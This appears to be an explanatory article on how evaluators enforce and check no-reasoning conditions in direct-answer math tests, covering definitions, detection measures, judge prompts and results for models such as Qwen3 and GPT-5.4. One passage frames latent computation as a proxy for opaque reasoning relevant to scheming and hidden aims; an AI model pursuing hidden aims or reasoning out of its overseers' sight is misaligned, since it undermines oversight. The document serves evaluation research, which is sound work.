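# Enforcing and verifying no-reasoning conditions in direct-answer math evaluations

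## What a no-reasoning condition is

A no-reasoning condition is a test set-up in which a language model must answer a question without producing intermediate steps, either in its visible reply or in a reasoning channel that the provider hides. Evaluators use it mostly for mathematics, where writing out steps helps models a great deal and correct answers are easy to recognise. Models often break the condition by writing steps after being told not to, or by writing them where the evaluator does not look, and the score then means little. What counts as a breach depends on how these models produce text.

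### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a single digit. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the network as taking an input and producing one token. One such run is called a forward pass. The surrounding software adds the new token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text until the reply ends, so a forty-token reply takes forty forward passes.

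In each pass, a network of 28 layers applies 28 rounds of computation to the text and then produces a token, whether the question is hard or easy. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Ceiling of a Task* that a longer prompt gives the network more material to process in parallel but no extra rounds in sequence. Extra rounds come only from producing a token and feeding it back in as input.

Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens and sends 30 pens back. The product is 96, and 66 pens are left. If the model writes "96" on the way to the answer, every later pass has 96 in its input, and only the subtraction remains. If the reply has to open with the answer, the layers have to do the multiplication and the subtraction together, or reach 66 by some other route. A two-step sum may well fit inside 28 layers. The proofs in *Ceiling of a Task* don't rule this out, because they concern problems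 whose length grows without limit.

Written intermediate steps are called chain of thought. Around 2022, researchers found that models did much better on word problems after seeing examples with the steps written out. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that accuracy rose from 16% to 47% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level problems that take two to eight steps. Newer models write a chain of thought by default, often a very long one, in a separate block of text before the reply. A thinking mode turns this on, and some providers add a reasoning-effort setting that controls how much the model reasons.

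The evaluator can read that stretch of text if the model's weights are public, but often can't if the model is commercial. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* explains that reasoning tokens take up room in the model's context but are invisible through the API (the interface through which programs send requests to the model). OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* adds that users see them only in summarised form. This is called hidden reasoning, but it is hidden only from the evaluator. The model reads back a "96" in its hidden text just as it would read back a visible one.

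Latent computation is different. It means work done in the network's internal activations, with no text at all.

### Why evaluators want direct-answer scores

A direct answer is a reply that contains the final answer and nothing else of substance. Researchers often score such replies to learn how much latent computation a model can do. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Ryan Greenblatt treats opaque reasoning ability as a risk factor for scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding them from its developers. He uses how well models solve maths problems immediately as a proxy for that ability. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* addresses the same concern by measuring the longest path a computation can take through an architecture without passing through something a person could interpret, such as a written chain of thought.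 A direct-answer score measures what a trained model does within the limit set by its architecture. If some of the answers came from a hidden chain of thought, the score no longer measures latent computation alone.

A no-reasoning condition also serves as a baseline for measuring how much written steps help. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested three open models with and without written steps. The steps raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on GSM8K and MATH (a set of competition problems), and by 0 to 4.6 points on two multiple-choice benchmarks of general knowledge and science. The largest model, Qwen-2.5-32B, went from 39.9% to 93.8% on GSM8K.

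The gap is so large that its direction isn't in doubt, but its exact size is less certain because the direct-answer runs relied on an instruction plus a length cap, which was 32 tokens for GSM8K. The working for the pen problem, "12 × 8 = 96, 96 − 30 = 66", is 25 characters long and would fit under that cap even at one token per character. Any working that fit under the cap would raise the direct score and shrink the measured gain, while any that the cap cut off halfway would do the opposite. Another baseline comes from He and colleagues, who let open reasoning models write their chains, erase the chains, and then ask for the answer. This lowers accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points on MATH-500 and AIME, two sets of competition problems.

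Direct answers are also used to test for memorisation. A model that saw a benchmark question in training may have learned to go straight from question to answer. Written working hides this, because a model that reasons well gets the question right whether or not it memorised the answer. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) removes the working and compares accuracy on the original questions with accuracy on rewritten ones that keep the logic but change the numbers. The pen problem, for example, could become 14 boxes of 7 with 25 sent back. The answer would change from 66 to 73, so a memorised answer would be wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose developers confirm that they trained it on MATH, directly answered 49.3% of the original MATH questions correctly and 31.3% of the altered ones. On GSM1K, a benchmark published after that model's training, the two figures were 23.3%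 and 22.2%, close enough that the test found no evidence of memorisation.

Evaluators need the altered questions because a model with a high direct score may have computed the answers silently rather than memorized them. Researchers who study latent computation need the same comparison. About 18 of those 49 points on the original MATH questions appear to come from memory, and an evaluator who used only the published wording would have credited them to silent calculation.

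### Five replies to the pen problem

Suppose that the evaluator asks for the number alone, in an answer box (a marker that lets a program find the final answer), and collects these replies:

- "66"
- "12 × 8 = 96, 96 − 30 = 66"
- an answer box containing "96 − 30 = 66"
- a row of dots, then "66"
- "66", after 200 hidden tokens

A program that checks only the last number marks all five replies correct. The plain "66" is what the evaluator wanted, provided that no hidden text came before it. The reply with both equations visibly breaks the condition.

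An equation inside the box also breaks the condition, and it is much easier to miss, because a check that removes the box and inspects the remaining text finds nothing. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of how far models keep reasoning under instructions to stop, includes a reply from Qwen3-235B to a GSM8K question with "170 + 23 − 20 − 13 = 160" in the box. As they point out, their scoring for that batch of replies discards the box and its contents, so it misses any inference made there. In the pen version, the model did the multiplication silently, since 96 appears without any working, and wrote out only the subtraction. That still breaks the condition, because the forward passes that produced "66" had "96 − 30" as input.

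Filler dots are harder to judge. They contain no information about the problem and are not reasoning steps, but each dot the model writes is a token that requires another forward pass, and some earlier work found that filler recovers part of the gain from written steps. An evaluator who allows dots is therefore no longer testing immediate answers.

The last reply looks the same as the first but has a higher token count. An answer on OpenAI's community forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, gives a larger example in which 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer are billed as about 3,300 output tokens. A "66" that uses a little over 200 output tokens was not an immediate answer. Two hundred tokens is more than enough to write 96, check it and subtract, so this reply breaks the condition as much as the one that shows both equations.

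### Three definitions

The five replies come apart differently depending on how strict the evaluator means to be. Three definitions cover the range, from loosest to tightest:

1. No visible step. Nothing that the evaluator can read, either ahead of the answer or inside the answer box, moves from the facts in the question towards the result.
2. Answer only. No text of any kind comes before the answer, and the model generates no hidden reasoning.
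3. Single pass. One forward pass fixes the whole answer.

| Reply | No visible step | Answer only | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| "66" | meets it | meets it, if nothing was hidden | meets it only if "66" is one token |
| "12 × 8 = 96, 96 − 30 = 66" | breaks it | breaks it | breaks it |
| box containing "96 − 30 = 66" | breaks it | breaks it | breaks it |
| dots, then "66" | meets it | breaks it | breaks it |
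| "66" after 200 hidden tokens | meets it | breaks it | breaks it |

An explanation that follows the answer cannot have helped produce it, because the model generates tokens in order. The explanation does matter if the model then revises its answer and the evaluator scores the revision.

The no-visible-step definition is good enough for a rough baseline on an open model whose every token the evaluator can read. It is worthless for a model with a hidden channel, as the bottom row shows. Answer only is the sensible working standard for most direct-answer maths tests, and it is the definition that matches the idea of producing no intermediate steps, visible or hidden.

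Greenblatt's title refers to a single pass, but as Kurtulush notes, a reply of several tokens takes several passes. The four models that Merin (2026) tests in *Copied, Mixed or Computed* give each digit its own token, so "66" takes two passes, and the pass that produces the second 6 has the first as input. That hardly matters here, because the difficult digit comes first and the last digit follows from 2 × 8 alone. With a longer answer, the extra passes could help the model compute the result. An evaluator who wants exactly one pass needs an answer that is one token long.

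### Latent computation, and signs that prove nothing

All of these definitions restrict what the model writes, but none forbids latent computation, which the test is meant to measure. There is good evidence that models do compute this way. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) reviews findings that internal states often hold a decisive part of the computation before it appears in the text, and Anthropic reports that its Claude models have an internal workspace they can use for deliberate reasoning.

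A correct "66" is weaker evidence that the model computed the 96. Merin finds a clear case of an unwritten intermediate in Qwen2.5-7B, which was asked for the capital of the country where a given city lies. The model never writes the country, yet swapping its internal trace of one country for another's usually changes the capital it gives. Merin found little sign of this in two-step sums with small numbers. For correctly answered problems, Merin replaced the model's whole internal state with that from another problem, at every position between the first sum's equation and the token before the answer. In only 0.2 to 0.3% of pairs did the reply change to the one expected if the model were carrying the first sum's answer forward. This is one independent researcher's work on fairly small models, but it is a reason to read a direct-answer score as a measure of what the model gets right without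 writing, and to leave open whether it followed the steps a person would.

A missing thinking tag (the marker that sets off a reasoning trace), a short reply, or a setting called "off" does not by itself satisfy any of the three definitions, though evaluators often infer from these that a reply was free of reasoning. Without the tag, a model can put the same working in its ordinary reply. A short reply can also contain reasoning, since "96 − 30 = 66" is shorter than many introductory phrases that contain no reasoning. Lei and colleagues switched off thinking in DeepSeek-V4-Flash and still found explicit inference in 99.9% of its visible replies to open-ended maths questions.

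Some controls hide a model's reasoning from the evaluator without turning it off. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, has an effort setting that accepts "none" and a separate option that leaves reasoning tokens out of the response. An evaluator who used only the second option could receive just "66" for the pen problem from a model that had reasoned at full length.

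## Deciding what counts as reasoning in the visible response

Whatever the settings, the evaluator has to decide whether the visible response breaks the no-reasoning condition. The evaluator should choose the rule for deciding this before trying any prompts, because different rules favour different prompts.

Suppose one prompt makes a model answer the pen problem with "The answer is 66" on every run, while a blunter prompt gets "66" alone on nine runs out of ten and "96 − 30 = 66" on the tenth. If the rule forbids any extra text, the first prompt fails on every run and the second on one in ten. If it forbids only shown working, the first prompt never fails, and the second still fails on one run in ten. An evaluator who has already seen the accuracy under each prompt will be tempted to choose the rule that favors the result they prefer, perhaps without noticing.

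The choice of rule can matter a lot, at least in a neighbouring field. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compares three detectors on the same 10,276 reasoning traces, checking whether a model's written reasoning acknowledges using a hint planted in the question. Keyword patterns alone found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of traces, the same patterns backed by a panel of language models in 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 69.7%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of twelve models under the patterns plus panel and seventh under Sonnet. Young attributes the gap to the patterns detecting mentions of the hint, while Sonnet had to judge whether the hint was a reason for the answer. The percentages don't carry over to no-reasoning conditions, but the rules "contains text" and "contains a step" differ in much the same way.

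### Splitting the reply

In October 2026, Lei and colleagues published detailed rules for deciding what counts as reasoning in a visible response. They tested Qwen3 in three sizes (4B, 32B and 235B), DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash. The questions came from two yes/no benchmarks (BoolQ and StrategyQA), two multiple-choice benchmarks (MMLU and MMLU-Pro) and two open-ended maths benchmarks (GSM8K and MATH). They collected 477,240 replies across five prompt settings.

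They split each reply to a question *Q* into an answer *A* and a pre-answer text *T*. *A* is the last final answer that a program can parse. *T* is all the readable text before it, wherever that text appears: in a marked reasoning block, in the ordinary reply, or in a short lead-in such as "The answer is". If a model writes "The shop starts with 96 pens, so" and then puts 66 in the answer box, *T* is everything up to the box. (Lei and colleagues split replies differently when the evaluator has written the opening words, a case for a later section.)

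### Three measures

The answer-only rate, which they call the Empty-Thinking Rate or ETR, is the share of replies with nothing in *T*. For *N* replies,

$$\text{ETR} = 100\% \times \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i$$

where $e_i$ is 1 if $T_i$ is empty and 0 otherwise. In practice their program is a little stricter than the formula. It also requires an answer that it can parse, and no substantive text anywhere outside the answer box, including after it.

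Question relevance measures how closely *T* relates to the question. An embedding model turns a text into a vector (a long list of numbers) in such a way that related texts get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors then serves as a similarity score, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Writing $\phi$ for the embedding model,

$$\text{QRel}(Q,T) = \cos(\phi(Q), \phi(T)) = \frac{\phi(Q)\cdot\phi(T)}{\lVert\phi(Q)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(T)\rVert}$$

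with a score of 0 if *T* is empty. Lei and colleagues used Qwen3-Embedding-4B, which accepts an instruction along with the question, and told it to look for text containing reasoning that would help answer the question. The figure for a benchmark is the average over all replies, zeros included.

For the explicit inference rate (EIR), GPT-5.5 judges each non-empty *T* and gives it exactly one of five labels. The criteria below are shortened from the originals, and the pen examples are invented.

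| Label | Criterion | Example for the pen problem |
|---|---|---|
| Generic or off-topic | Lead-in, formatting or irrelevant text | "Sure, the answer is" |
| Paraphrase only | Restates the question or its facts without connecting them | "The shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens and returns 30." |
| Relevant, non-inferential | A relevant fact, definition or bare assertion | "Returned pens no longer count as stock." |
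| Explicit reasoning | A deduction, computation, comparison, elimination or similar step | "96 − 30 =" |
| Unclear | No reliable label possible | "pens 12 left 8 so" |

Only "explicit reasoning" counts:

$$\text{EIR} = 100\% \times \frac{n_{\text{explicit}}}{N}$$

where $n_{\text{explicit}}$ is the number of replies that get that label. A reply with an empty *T* never goes to the judge, but it still counts towards $N$. One step is enough, even if it is short, shallow or wrong, so "12 × 8 = 86" counts as explicit reasoning.

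The judge receives only the question and *T*. Lei and colleagues withhold the model's name, the prompt setting, the final answer, whether that answer was correct, and the relevance score. This is sensible, since a judge told that the prompt forbade reasoning might treat a borderline sentence more harshly. The judge must also quote the words that support its label. The quotes don't affect the score, but they let a person check the label quickly.

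### The pen replies under each measure

The table below shows the results for the five replies from the previous section. Lei and colleagues did not score them, so the relevance column shows only what the formula implies.

| Reply | Answer only? | Question relevance | Explicit inference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "66" | yes | 0 | no |
| "12 × 8 = 96, 96 − 30 = 66" | no | above 0, probably high | yes |
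| box containing "96 − 30 = 66" | yes, if the program can extract 66 | 0 | no |
| dots, then "66" | no, by the formula | probably low | no |
| "66" after 200 hidden tokens | no, if the provider reports them | 0 | no |

The equation in the box can get past all three measures, for the reason given earlier.

The formula and the program's wording can give different results for the row of dots. *T* has characters in it, so $e_i$ is 0, but one could argue that dots are not "substantive text". The dots fail under the answer-only definition from the previous section, so an evaluator who uses that definition should make the program fail any response with characters outside the box, apart from spaces and line breaks.

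The natural measure of compliance with that definition is the answer-only rate, or the explicit inference rate under the looser no-visible-step definition. Relevance does not measure compliance with either definition.

The choice between the two rates makes only a small difference on open-ended maths. Under a strict answer-only instruction, Qwen3-32B gave only the answer on about 41% of GSM8K and MATH questions combined, and wrote explicit inference on about 57%. Only the remaining 2 or 3% of replies contained harmless extra text, so when the model wrote anything besides the answer, it nearly always wrote working.

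The choice can matter a great deal on yes/no questions. When Lei and colleagues told the same model that a very short lead-in was allowed, its answer-only rate on BoolQ fell from 100% to 0%. The relevance score was 0.319, close to the 0.310 they got for one reply that opened with "The correct answer is:". The new text was therefore probably lead-ins with no reasoning, which the explicit inference rate would not have counted.

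### Do people agree with the measures?

To check the measures against human readers, Lei and colleagues sampled 600 replies, 100 from each benchmark. All were generated with thinking off, some with no further instruction and the rest with a strict instruction to answer without reasoning. *T* was empty in 198 of them. Five annotators each read the other 402, seeing only the question and *T*, and gave every text a relevance score from 1 to 5 and one of the judge's five labels.

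The annotators agreed with GPT-5.5 about whether a reply contained explicit inference on 98.8% of replies on average, and with Claude Opus 4.8, a second judge from a different company, on 96.7%. These averages include 198 empty replies, where agreement is automatic. Without those replies, agreement is about 98.2% and 95.1%. The annotators also agreed closely with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.948 for explicit inference against everything else and 0.873 for the full five labels.

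The annotators used the same criteria as the judge, though. Their agreement is good evidence that GPT-5.5 applies the criteria as people would, but much weaker evidence that the criteria define reasoning correctly for a maths test. They probably don't for one kind of reply, the bare 96 discussed below.

For relevance, the average Spearman correlation between the automatic score and the annotators' scores was 0.829, where 1 means identical rankings. The empty replies raise this correlation too, since they rank last on both scores by construction. A general-purpose embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, reached 0.809 without any special instruction, so the choice of embedding model made little difference.

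A manual check of whether *T* was empty in each of the 600 replies agreed with the program's answer-only verdict in 565 cases (94.2%). The other 35 differed because the program also requires the final answer to be readable in the permitted format, so a reply with no extra text can still fail if its box is missing or broken.

### Hard cases

**Paraphrase.** A reply that restates the question before answering fails the answer-only test, but it scores high on relevance and contains no explicit inference. Lei and colleagues checked whether such replies distort their averages and found very few. GPT-5.5 labelled 477 of the 477,240 replies (0.1%) as paraphrase only, and a program that detects near-verbatim copies of the question flagged 176. An evaluator who counts only explicit inference can ignore paraphrases at that rate, but one who wants immediate answers can't, because restating the question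 gives the model extra forward passes, as filler dots do.

**Generic lead-ins.** "The answer is" contains nothing specific to the question, so a test for working should allow it. Relevance is a poor basis for that test because no cut-off would separate a harmless phrase from a long digression. The four-word lead-in quoted above scored 0.310 for relevance, while 137 words of moral philosophy, which Gemini-3-Flash wrote before answering a yes/no question about the biblical Eve, scored 0.276. Lei and colleagues use relevance only as a complement to their other measures for detecting reasoning.

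A reply can give an intermediate value without showing how it was calculated, as in "96 pens at first. 66". The number 96 is not in the question, and writing it down is the help that a no-reasoning condition is meant to remove. However, a judge could fairly label the first sentence a relevant assertion without an inference step. For maths, the evaluator should therefore add to the judge's criteria that any number that is neither in the question nor the final answer counts as a step, unless it is plainly a label such as "Step 1".

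**Text after the answer.** An explanation that follows the answer breaks the strict answer-only rule but doesn't affect the other two measures, because *T* stops at the answer. This order occurred in only 62 of the 445,180 replies that the model wrote from the start and that had a readable box. Revisions are a bigger risk. Since *A* is the last parseable answer, if a reply gives 76, works through the sum and then gives 66, *T* includes both the first answer and the working, so the judge will find them. An evaluator who scores the last answer but examines only the text before the first one would credit the corrected 66 and miss the working that produced it.

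About 6.7% of the 477,240 replies had no readable answer box. The rate varied greatly by model, with 18 of 28,435 replies for GPT-5.4 and 3,798 of 28,435 for Gemini-3-Flash. An answer-only rate that counts these replies as failures confuses formatting errors with reasoning, since a model that omits the box hasn't necessarily reasoned. It is better to record unreadable answers separately and still check those replies for working.

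**Returned reasoning fields.** An API response holds the reply itself in a field called "content", and some providers return reasoning in a separate field, with a name such as "reasoning" or "reasoning_content". An evaluator who reads only "content" may see just "66" and miss the multiplication in the other field.

Lei and colleagues add any readable reasoning field to *T* before measuring anything. For their runs with supplied opening words, they report joining the reasoning fields to the leftover content in a fixed order, keeping only the first copy of any repeated part, and then appending any reasoning summaries not already included. Removing duplicates matters mostly for length counts, since the same text can appear under two field names.

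They also fail a response on the strict answer-only test if the provider reports that reasoning happened, even if it returns no reasoning text. That is probably why Gemini-3-Flash scored 0% answer-only on all six benchmarks, even under the strict instruction. Its lowest reasoning setting is "minimal", which they treat as nearly off. Redwood Research went further with Gemini 3 Pro and marked a response incorrect if it included any reasoning.

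### A cheap check for a small evaluation

Most evaluators don't have half a million replies to score or five annotators available. For a few hundred maths replies, a short sequence of checks gives most of the benefit of that larger effort, if the evaluator knows what reasoning each check fails to catch.

1. **Length.** A program joins all the returned text fields, removes the answer box and counts what remains. If nothing remains and the box holds only a number, the reply passes. The condition on the box catches "96 − 30 = 66" inside it.

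A length limit above zero is much less reliable, because a short equation fits under it. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) describes how Gan and colleagues used token count and the density of reasoning markers to detect thinking in replies that were supposed to have none. Those signals work for catching a model that slips back into long deliberation, but they would miss a single short equation.

2. **Operators and digits.** The program searches the remaining text for digits, for signs such as + and =, and for the typesetting commands that stand in for them. It then compares any numbers with those in the question. A new number that isn't the final answer is the strongest warning. "The shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens" contains digits but no new ones, and is probably just a restatement.

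This search misses working written in words, such as "ninety-six less thirty", and steps that use no numbers, such as "the sum of two odd numbers is even, so".

3. **A judge.** Every reply with text outside the box then goes to a language-model judge, including those that the search for digits did not flag. The judge gets the five labels, the extra line about intermediate values, and only the question and the text. This needn't be expensive. Young paid $48.99 to have Claude Sonnet 4 judge his 10,276 traces, or about half a cent each.

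Judges do worst on unclear cases. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that on a different task, classifying answers as accurate or not, judges were about 96% accurate overall but only 60 to 70% accurate on ambiguous items. More detailed prompts raised accuracy on the ambiguous items from 61.8% to 66.3%. Working in maths replies is usually easier to recognise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 agreed on 99.95% of GSM8K replies and 98.5% of MATH replies, against 96.3% on MMLU-Pro. Some of that agreement was easy to reach because so many of the maths replies contained obvious working.

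4. **A hand sample.** A person reads some of the replies with the model's name, the prompt and the correctness of the answer out of view. The sample should include replies that passed the earlier checks, since those are where undetected working would be.

If the reader finds no violations in 60 randomly chosen passes, the true violation rate among all passes could still be as high as about 5%, by the usual rule of dividing three by the sample size. For an evaluation of 200 or 300 short replies, reading them all is easier.

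A second judge model may not be an adequate substitute for the human reader. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that when one judge gets an item wrong, another gives the same wrong verdict more often than it would if their errors were independent. Two judges that agree may therefore be making the same mistake, such as accepting a bare "96" as a harmless fact. A person reading the same replies is more likely to notice the mistake but, like the program, can't see reasoning that the provider never returned.

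## Turning thinking off and asking for the answer only

Once evaluators have a rule for detecting written working, they can try three simple ways to prevent it. If the model is a hybrid, meaning it offers thinking and no-thinking modes with the same weights, they can turn thinking off. They can tell the model in the prompt to give only the answer. They can also begin the prompt with solved examples whose solutions are just numbers, so that the model has a pattern to copy.

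The thinking switch controls only the separate reasoning block, and instructions and examples make an answer-only reply more likely but don't guarantee it. How well these tools work varies widely between models, so the evaluator has to measure it each time.

### Five settings

Lei and colleagues tested the switch and three instructions under settings that they number M1 to M5.

| Setting | Thinking switch | Words added to the prompt |
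|---|---|---|
| M1, thinking on | on | none |
| M2, thinking off | off | none |
| M3, step by step | off | "Think step by step." |
| M4, soft instruction | off | "A very short lead-in is allowed, but do not explain." |
| M5, strict instruction | off | "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." |

Every prompt also contained the question and a request to put the final answer in a box. A later section covers the sixth setting, in which the evaluator writes the beginning of the model's answer.

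They ran Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B locally and turned thinking off with the enable_thinking parameter. For the larger models they used the providers' own controls, such as a reasoning effort of "none" for GPT-5.4. Their averages for models with thinking fully off leave out Gemini-3-Flash and cover the other five.

They set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it. The model then always picks its most probable next token, so differences between M2 and M5 should come from the wording and not from chance. With thinking off, they capped replies at 1,024 tokens on the two smaller Qwen models and 8,192 on the others. A full solution to a school-level problem fits easily within either limit.

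### What the switch does on its own

The table gives the explicit inference rate for each type of question.

| Type of question | Thinking off (M2) | Strict instruction (M5) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 5.15% | 0.12% |
| Multiple choice | 45.57% | 5.39% |
| Open-ended maths | 99.69% | 62.00% |

With thinking off and no further instruction, most models gave a bare answer to 80% or more of the yes/no questions, but nearly every reply to open-ended maths questions contained working. Qwen3-4B, for example, wrote 84 words before answering one MATH question, rewriting 4 as 2², turning the equation into 2⁸ = 2²ˣ and solving for *x* in its ordinary reply. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, found working in 98.55% of the open-ended replies, so the result hardly depends on which model did the labelling.

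With thinking turned off, adding "Think step by step" changed the accuracy of the three Qwen models by one percentage point or less on both GSM8K and MATH. Qwen3-32B, for instance, went from 93.4% to 94.2% on GSM8K and from 72.3% to 72.5% on MATH. If turning thinking off had removed the working, asking for it back should have raised accuracy much more. A maths score taken with thinking off and no other control is therefore a score with written steps, and an evaluator who reports it as a direct-answer score mislabels it.

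On yes/no questions, turning thinking off does produce bare answers, but adding "Think step by step" brings the reasoning back. The phrase lowered the answer-only rate on BoolQ from 100% to 38.3% for Qwen3-32B and from 98.1% to 2.3% for Qwen3-4B. On one BoolQ question with thinking off, Qwen3-235B gave only a boxed "no" without the phrase, but wrote 124 words before giving the same answer with it. The phrase also raised the three Qwen models' accuracy by 3.5 to 5.4 points on StrategyQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

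GPT-5.4 was the main exception, and still gave mostly bare answers to yes/no and multiple-choice questions when the prompt asked for steps. In the other models, a request for steps can bring out written reasoning even with thinking turned off. Many prompt templates for maths benchmarks include such a request, so an evaluator who reuses a template should check for one and delete it.

The multiple-choice figure of 45.57% is an average over law, history, medicine and many other subjects, so it doesn't show what happens on maths. With thinking off, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B gave a bare answer to 52.2% and 79.2% of all MMLU questions, respectively, but to none of the 270 four-option questions on high-school maths.

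A thinking-on run is a poor upper reference if the token limit is tight. Qwen3-32B scored 59.1% on MATH with thinking on and 72.3% with it off. Lei and colleagues limited the local models' thinking-on replies to 4,096 tokens, and the most likely explanation for the lower score is that many reasoning traces hit the limit before reaching an answer. To measure how much accuracy a model loses by answering directly, evaluators should compare its direct score with its best score when it has enough tokens to finish its reasoning.

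### Asking for the answer only

The strict instruction reduces explicit inference far more than the switch alone. It removes it almost completely on yes/no questions, and on multiple choice it cuts it from nearly half of replies to about one in twenty. But on open-ended maths, 62% of replies still contain a reasoning step.

Ambiguity in the instruction probably isn't the reason. When Lei and colleagues prompted a GPT model to explain the sentence, its output described a reply containing the result and no derivation, with "378" as an example reply to "What is 27 × 14?". That is only one model's output, but it matches the plain meaning of the words.

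The 62% figure pools replies from models that behaved in opposite ways, so it doesn't describe a typical model. Under the strict instruction, explicit inference appeared in 97.78% of Qwen3-4B's replies to open-ended questions, 56.73% of Qwen3-32B's and 98.90% of Qwen3-235B's, but in almost none of GPT-5.4's. Lei and colleagues ran the two local Qwen models on the full test sets and the other four on 1,000 questions per maths benchmark, so those two supplied about 61% of the maths replies. Weighting all six models equally would lower the overall figure to about 51%.

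Across the five models with thinking fully off, the strict instruction raised the average answer-only rate on open-ended maths from near zero to roughly 40%, and average accuracy fell by about 15 points. A MATH question that asked for the smallest value shows how the loss can happen. With thinking off, Qwen3-4B wrote 61 words and correctly answered −9. Under the strict instruction, it gave a short reply with the answer 9. Lei and colleagues suggest that the model needed the written work to check that its answer was the smallest value.

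On maths, the soft instruction often seems to suppress more working than the strict one, although Lei and colleagues rank it as weaker. Qwen3-32B scored 36.9% on MATH under the soft wording and 66.1% under the strict wording. The text before its answers had an average question relevance of 0.306 under the soft wording, about the level of a generic lead-in, and 0.625 under the strict wording.

The other two Qwen models also scored lower on both maths benchmarks with the soft instruction. Qwen3-235B, for example, got 86.4% on GSM8K with the soft instruction and 96.2% with the strict one. Only Qwen3-32B on GSM8K scored higher with the soft instruction, at 51.8% compared with 44.4%.

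Relevance is an imperfect sign of reasoning, but here the accuracy figures support the same conclusion. It isn't clear why the milder instruction works better. A model allowed to write a few words may use them on a harmless lead-in and then answer. Evaluators can't tell from reading two instructions which one will suppress more working, so they should try several on a small set of questions that won't be in the final test. They should choose between them by how often the replies contain working, not by the answer-only rate, which counts a permitted lead-in as a failure.

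### When a high score means the instruction failed

The average accuracy loss of 15 points combines models that ignored the strict instruction and lost nothing with models that followed it and lost a lot. The table shows each model's answer-only rate under the strict instruction with thinking fully off, and the change in accuracy compared with turning thinking off alone.

| Model | GSM8K: answer-only | GSM8K: accuracy change | MATH: answer-only | MATH: accuracy change |
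|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | +0.1 | 2.0% | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.2% | −49.0 | 26.8% | −6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.5% | +0.9 | 1.2% | −1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.8% | −25.1 | 60.9% | −16.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | −22.7 | 99.8% | −28.5 |

On GSM8K, the three models that mostly complied lost about 32 points of accuracy on average. The other two kept writing their solutions, and their accuracy changed by less than a point.

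Under the strict instruction, Qwen3-235B scores 96.2% on GSM8K, Qwen3-4B scores 90.0% and Qwen3-32B scores 44.4%. Of the three, only Qwen3-32B's score is useful evidence of latent computation. Qwen3-4B gave no bare answers, so its score doesn't show that it can do twice as much arithmetic as the larger Qwen3-32B without writing out its reasoning.

A little algebra shows how much of a score comes from direct answers. Let $w$ be the share of replies that aren't answer-only, $W$ the accuracy of those replies, and $D$ the accuracy of the answer-only ones. The overall score is then

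$$S = wW + (1-w)D$$

and the evaluator wants to know $D$. For Qwen3-235B on GSM8K, $1-w$ is 0.005. Whether its direct answers were all right or all wrong would change $S$ by half a point, so the 96.2% contains practically no information about $D$.

For Qwen3-32B on GSM8K, $1-w$ is 0.932, so the overall score limits $D$ to a fairly narrow range, from about 40% if the replies that broke the rule were all correct to about 48% if they were all wrong. For the same model on MATH, $1-w$ is only 0.268, and the overall score of 66.1% is compatible with any value of $D$ from 0 to 100%.

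Even the narrow range for GSM8K applies only to the questions on which the model complied. If the model tends to write steps on harder questions, the ones it answered directly are easier than the benchmark as a whole, and $D$ overstates how well it could do on the full benchmark.

A large fall in accuracy is weak evidence that the instruction to give only the answer took effect, and an unchanged score is a reason to read the replies. Neither replaces counting the replies that show working, because broken formatting can also lower accuracy, and a model may be able to solve the problems without writing out any steps, especially if they are easy.

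The pattern was the same on MMLU's multiple-choice high-school maths questions, where the strict instruction raised Qwen3-32B's answer-only rate from 0% to 75.6% and lowered its accuracy from 92.2% to 74.8%. Qwen3-4B's answer-only rate rose only to 37.4%, and its accuracy fell from 89.6% to 76.3%. The two models' final accuracies were within two points of each other, but Qwen3-32B showed working in at most a quarter of its replies, while Qwen3-4B probably did so in well over half.

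### Showing the model bare answers

Besides describing the answer format in an instruction, an evaluator can demonstrate it with solved examples in the prompt. Language models tend to continue patterns in their input, so if the prompt contains four questions, each followed directly by a number, the model is very likely to follow the fifth with a number too.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, used this design to study Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its input through the same four blocks of layers many times before it produces a token. With 16 loops and two more blocks at each end, every token gets 68 blocks of computation. The researchers wanted to know whether Huginn works through a problem step by step inside these loops, so any steps it wrote down would have spoiled the test.

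Their system message (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) was "You are a concise and helpful assistant. Always return only the final answer straightway." Four arithmetic questions with bare answers followed it, such as "What is (9 + 8) * 2?" with the answer "34". When they tested Huginn on GSM8K, they instead used eight word problems, each also followed by only a number. One asked how many trees workers planted in a grove that went from 15 trees to 21, with the answer "6".

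The examples also show the model what kind of answer to give. For an analysis that needed single-digit answers, Lu and colleagues replaced the four examples with others whose answers were 7, 6, 7 and 5. For the pen problem, an evaluator would likewise choose short word problems from outside the test, with whole-number answers close in size to that problem's answer.

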